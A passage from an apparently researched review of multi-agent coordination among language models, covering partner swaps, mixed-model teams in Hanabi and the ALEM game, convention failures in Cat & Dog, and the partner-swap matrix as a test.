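| Same system prompt as the rest of the team | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| Also no marked reasoning blocks | 8.7 | 73.1 |
| Also the team's format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| Also imitation of the old member | 2.9 | 85.3 |

Replacing one team member with a model that had five times as many parameters lowered the team's score by 18.3 points. Giving the new model the same prompts and formats as its teammates recovered 12.1 of those points, about two thirds. Anyone who swaps models without matching prompts and formats will mistake a formatting problem for a learned convention.

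The remaining 6.2 points are a better candidate. Imitating a much weaker model cut the drop by more than half and left the team 8.5 points higher after further training. An 8-billion-parameter model has little mathematics to learn from one with 1.5 billion, so the benefit probably came from writing in the way its teammates expected. Imitation could also have helped by giving the newcomer practice on the team's kind of conversation, or by making later updates more stable. To separate these explanations, Xie and colleagues could have inserted a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another run of the same training, which would have differed from the old member only in its history with these partners, with the same ability, format and amount of practice.

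### Teams of strangers

Models from different developers have not been trained together, so they cannot have learned a shared code. They still seem to combine fairly well in Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues tested teams of two to five players. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. In five-player teams, adding one Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, although it took only a fifth of the turns. Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because it comes from one pair of models.

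The contrast with the programs of 2020 arises partly because those programs had higher scores, which could fall further. They were trained from scratch and reached 24 points with the help of elaborate codes, but their hints were useless to a partner with a different code. The best language models averaged only about 15 to 18 points, so they were probably relying on simpler hints that any competent player can follow.

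Some of the skill needed with strangers can be learned without any team training. Ramesh and colleagues trained a single 4-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Hanabi positions, with rewards based on another model's ratings of the possible moves. When the model played Hanabi with copies of itself, its score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3. It also improved at a different game, in which ten players must choose numbers that add up to a hidden target and learn only whether their total was too high or too low. Ten copies of the model won 73% of these games, up from 61%, and a repeat of the test gave nearly the same gain.

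Mixed teams did worse on joint tasks in ALEM, a survival game introduced in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026). Three agents explore, make tools and fight, and the joint tasks require two or three of them to act together or in quick succession. Tessera and colleagues ran six mixed teams on the hardest setting and compared each team's score with the average its members got in teams of their own copies. All six scored lower on the joint tasks, by an average of 3.3 points on a scale where 100 is the maximum reward, but five did better on the rest of the game.

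The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a mixed team can score below its members' average and still fall between the weakest and the strongest. Three of the six ALEM teams did. The other three scored below the team made up only of copies of their weakest member, two of them only slightly. The third, which combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with two Gemma models, scored 5.0% on the joint tasks, whereas the three models' single-model teams scored 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8%. Giving the same three models different roles raised the score to 8.6%, so part of the loss came from poorly assigned roles.

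ALEM also allows a rough comparison with agents that did train together. Tessera and colleagues trained small neural networks on the game from scratch for up to a billion steps. On the joint tasks of the hardest setting, the best network scored 17.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no training on the game, scored 17.5%. On the easiest setting, the trained networks led 22.0% to 18.0%. General ability did not guarantee cooperation. GPT-5.4 came second among the 13 language models on the rest of the game but scored only 4.2% on the joint tasks.

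Gemini's score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% when Tessera and colleagues removed the messages between agents. The agents had used these messages to propose targets, assign actions and agree on timing. Agents that can settle these things in plain language during the game have less need for a convention learned beforehand.

Without that opportunity, frontier models often fail. Hayler and colleagues at Oxford gave models the rules of Cat & Dog and told them to play well with independently developed partners. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points guaranteed by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, after writing that it had no reason to prefer this choice to the opposite. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as meaning a dog and described that as the natural convention. Several models turned the light on regardless of the animal, so Bob could not use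 it to tell which animal it was.

Sharing the same weights did not solve the problem. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and always turned the light on. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy until they were told the same thing. Newer models are not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

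Common knowledge from pretraining can sometimes replace a learned code. When Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for a game of matching letters to numbers, nearly all of them paired A with 1 and C with 2, and their programs worked together. The same approach failed in Cat & Dog. Some models matched "cat" with "on" by alphabetical logic, and others treated "off" as 0 and matched it with "cat".

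A short shared instruction helped more reliably. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, every pair in Cat & Dog removed the wall and scored 5. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made the models too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played.

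### The partner-swap matrix

A full partner-swap test trains the same team from $k$ random seeds and tries every combination of members. For a team of two, let $S_{ij}$ be the score when the first member comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The average loss from working with a stranger is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}S_{ii}-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}.$$

A partner-swap matrix tests every pairing of members from parallel training runs, so training a two-member team with five seeds gives 20 mixed pairs. Qu and colleagues filled in such matrices for their small games, but their language-model test only pairs models of different sizes. The SAT and TeamTR experiments bring in new models instead of members from parallel runs. DAC pairs searchers and generators from different stages of a single run. Feng and colleagues moved their trained member to new workflows but retrained it for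 new teammates. None of these studies contains a full partner-swap matrix for co-trained language models, so the size of the loss from swapping partners is still unknown.

Pairs of solo-trained models should go through the same test. The failures in Cat & Dog show that models can be incompatible even if they have never trained together. Without this control, researchers might wrongly attribute an existing incompatibility to joint training.

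Replacing a teammate after training seems most likely to cause failures when team members cannot discuss their work. In Liu and colleagues' coding pairs, for example, the agent writing the main function usually has to call a helper function it has not seen. If agents trained in one run learn to use helpers that return a list, and agents trained in another learn to use helpers that return a count, a mixed pair's program will crash even though each agent's code would have worked with its original partner's.
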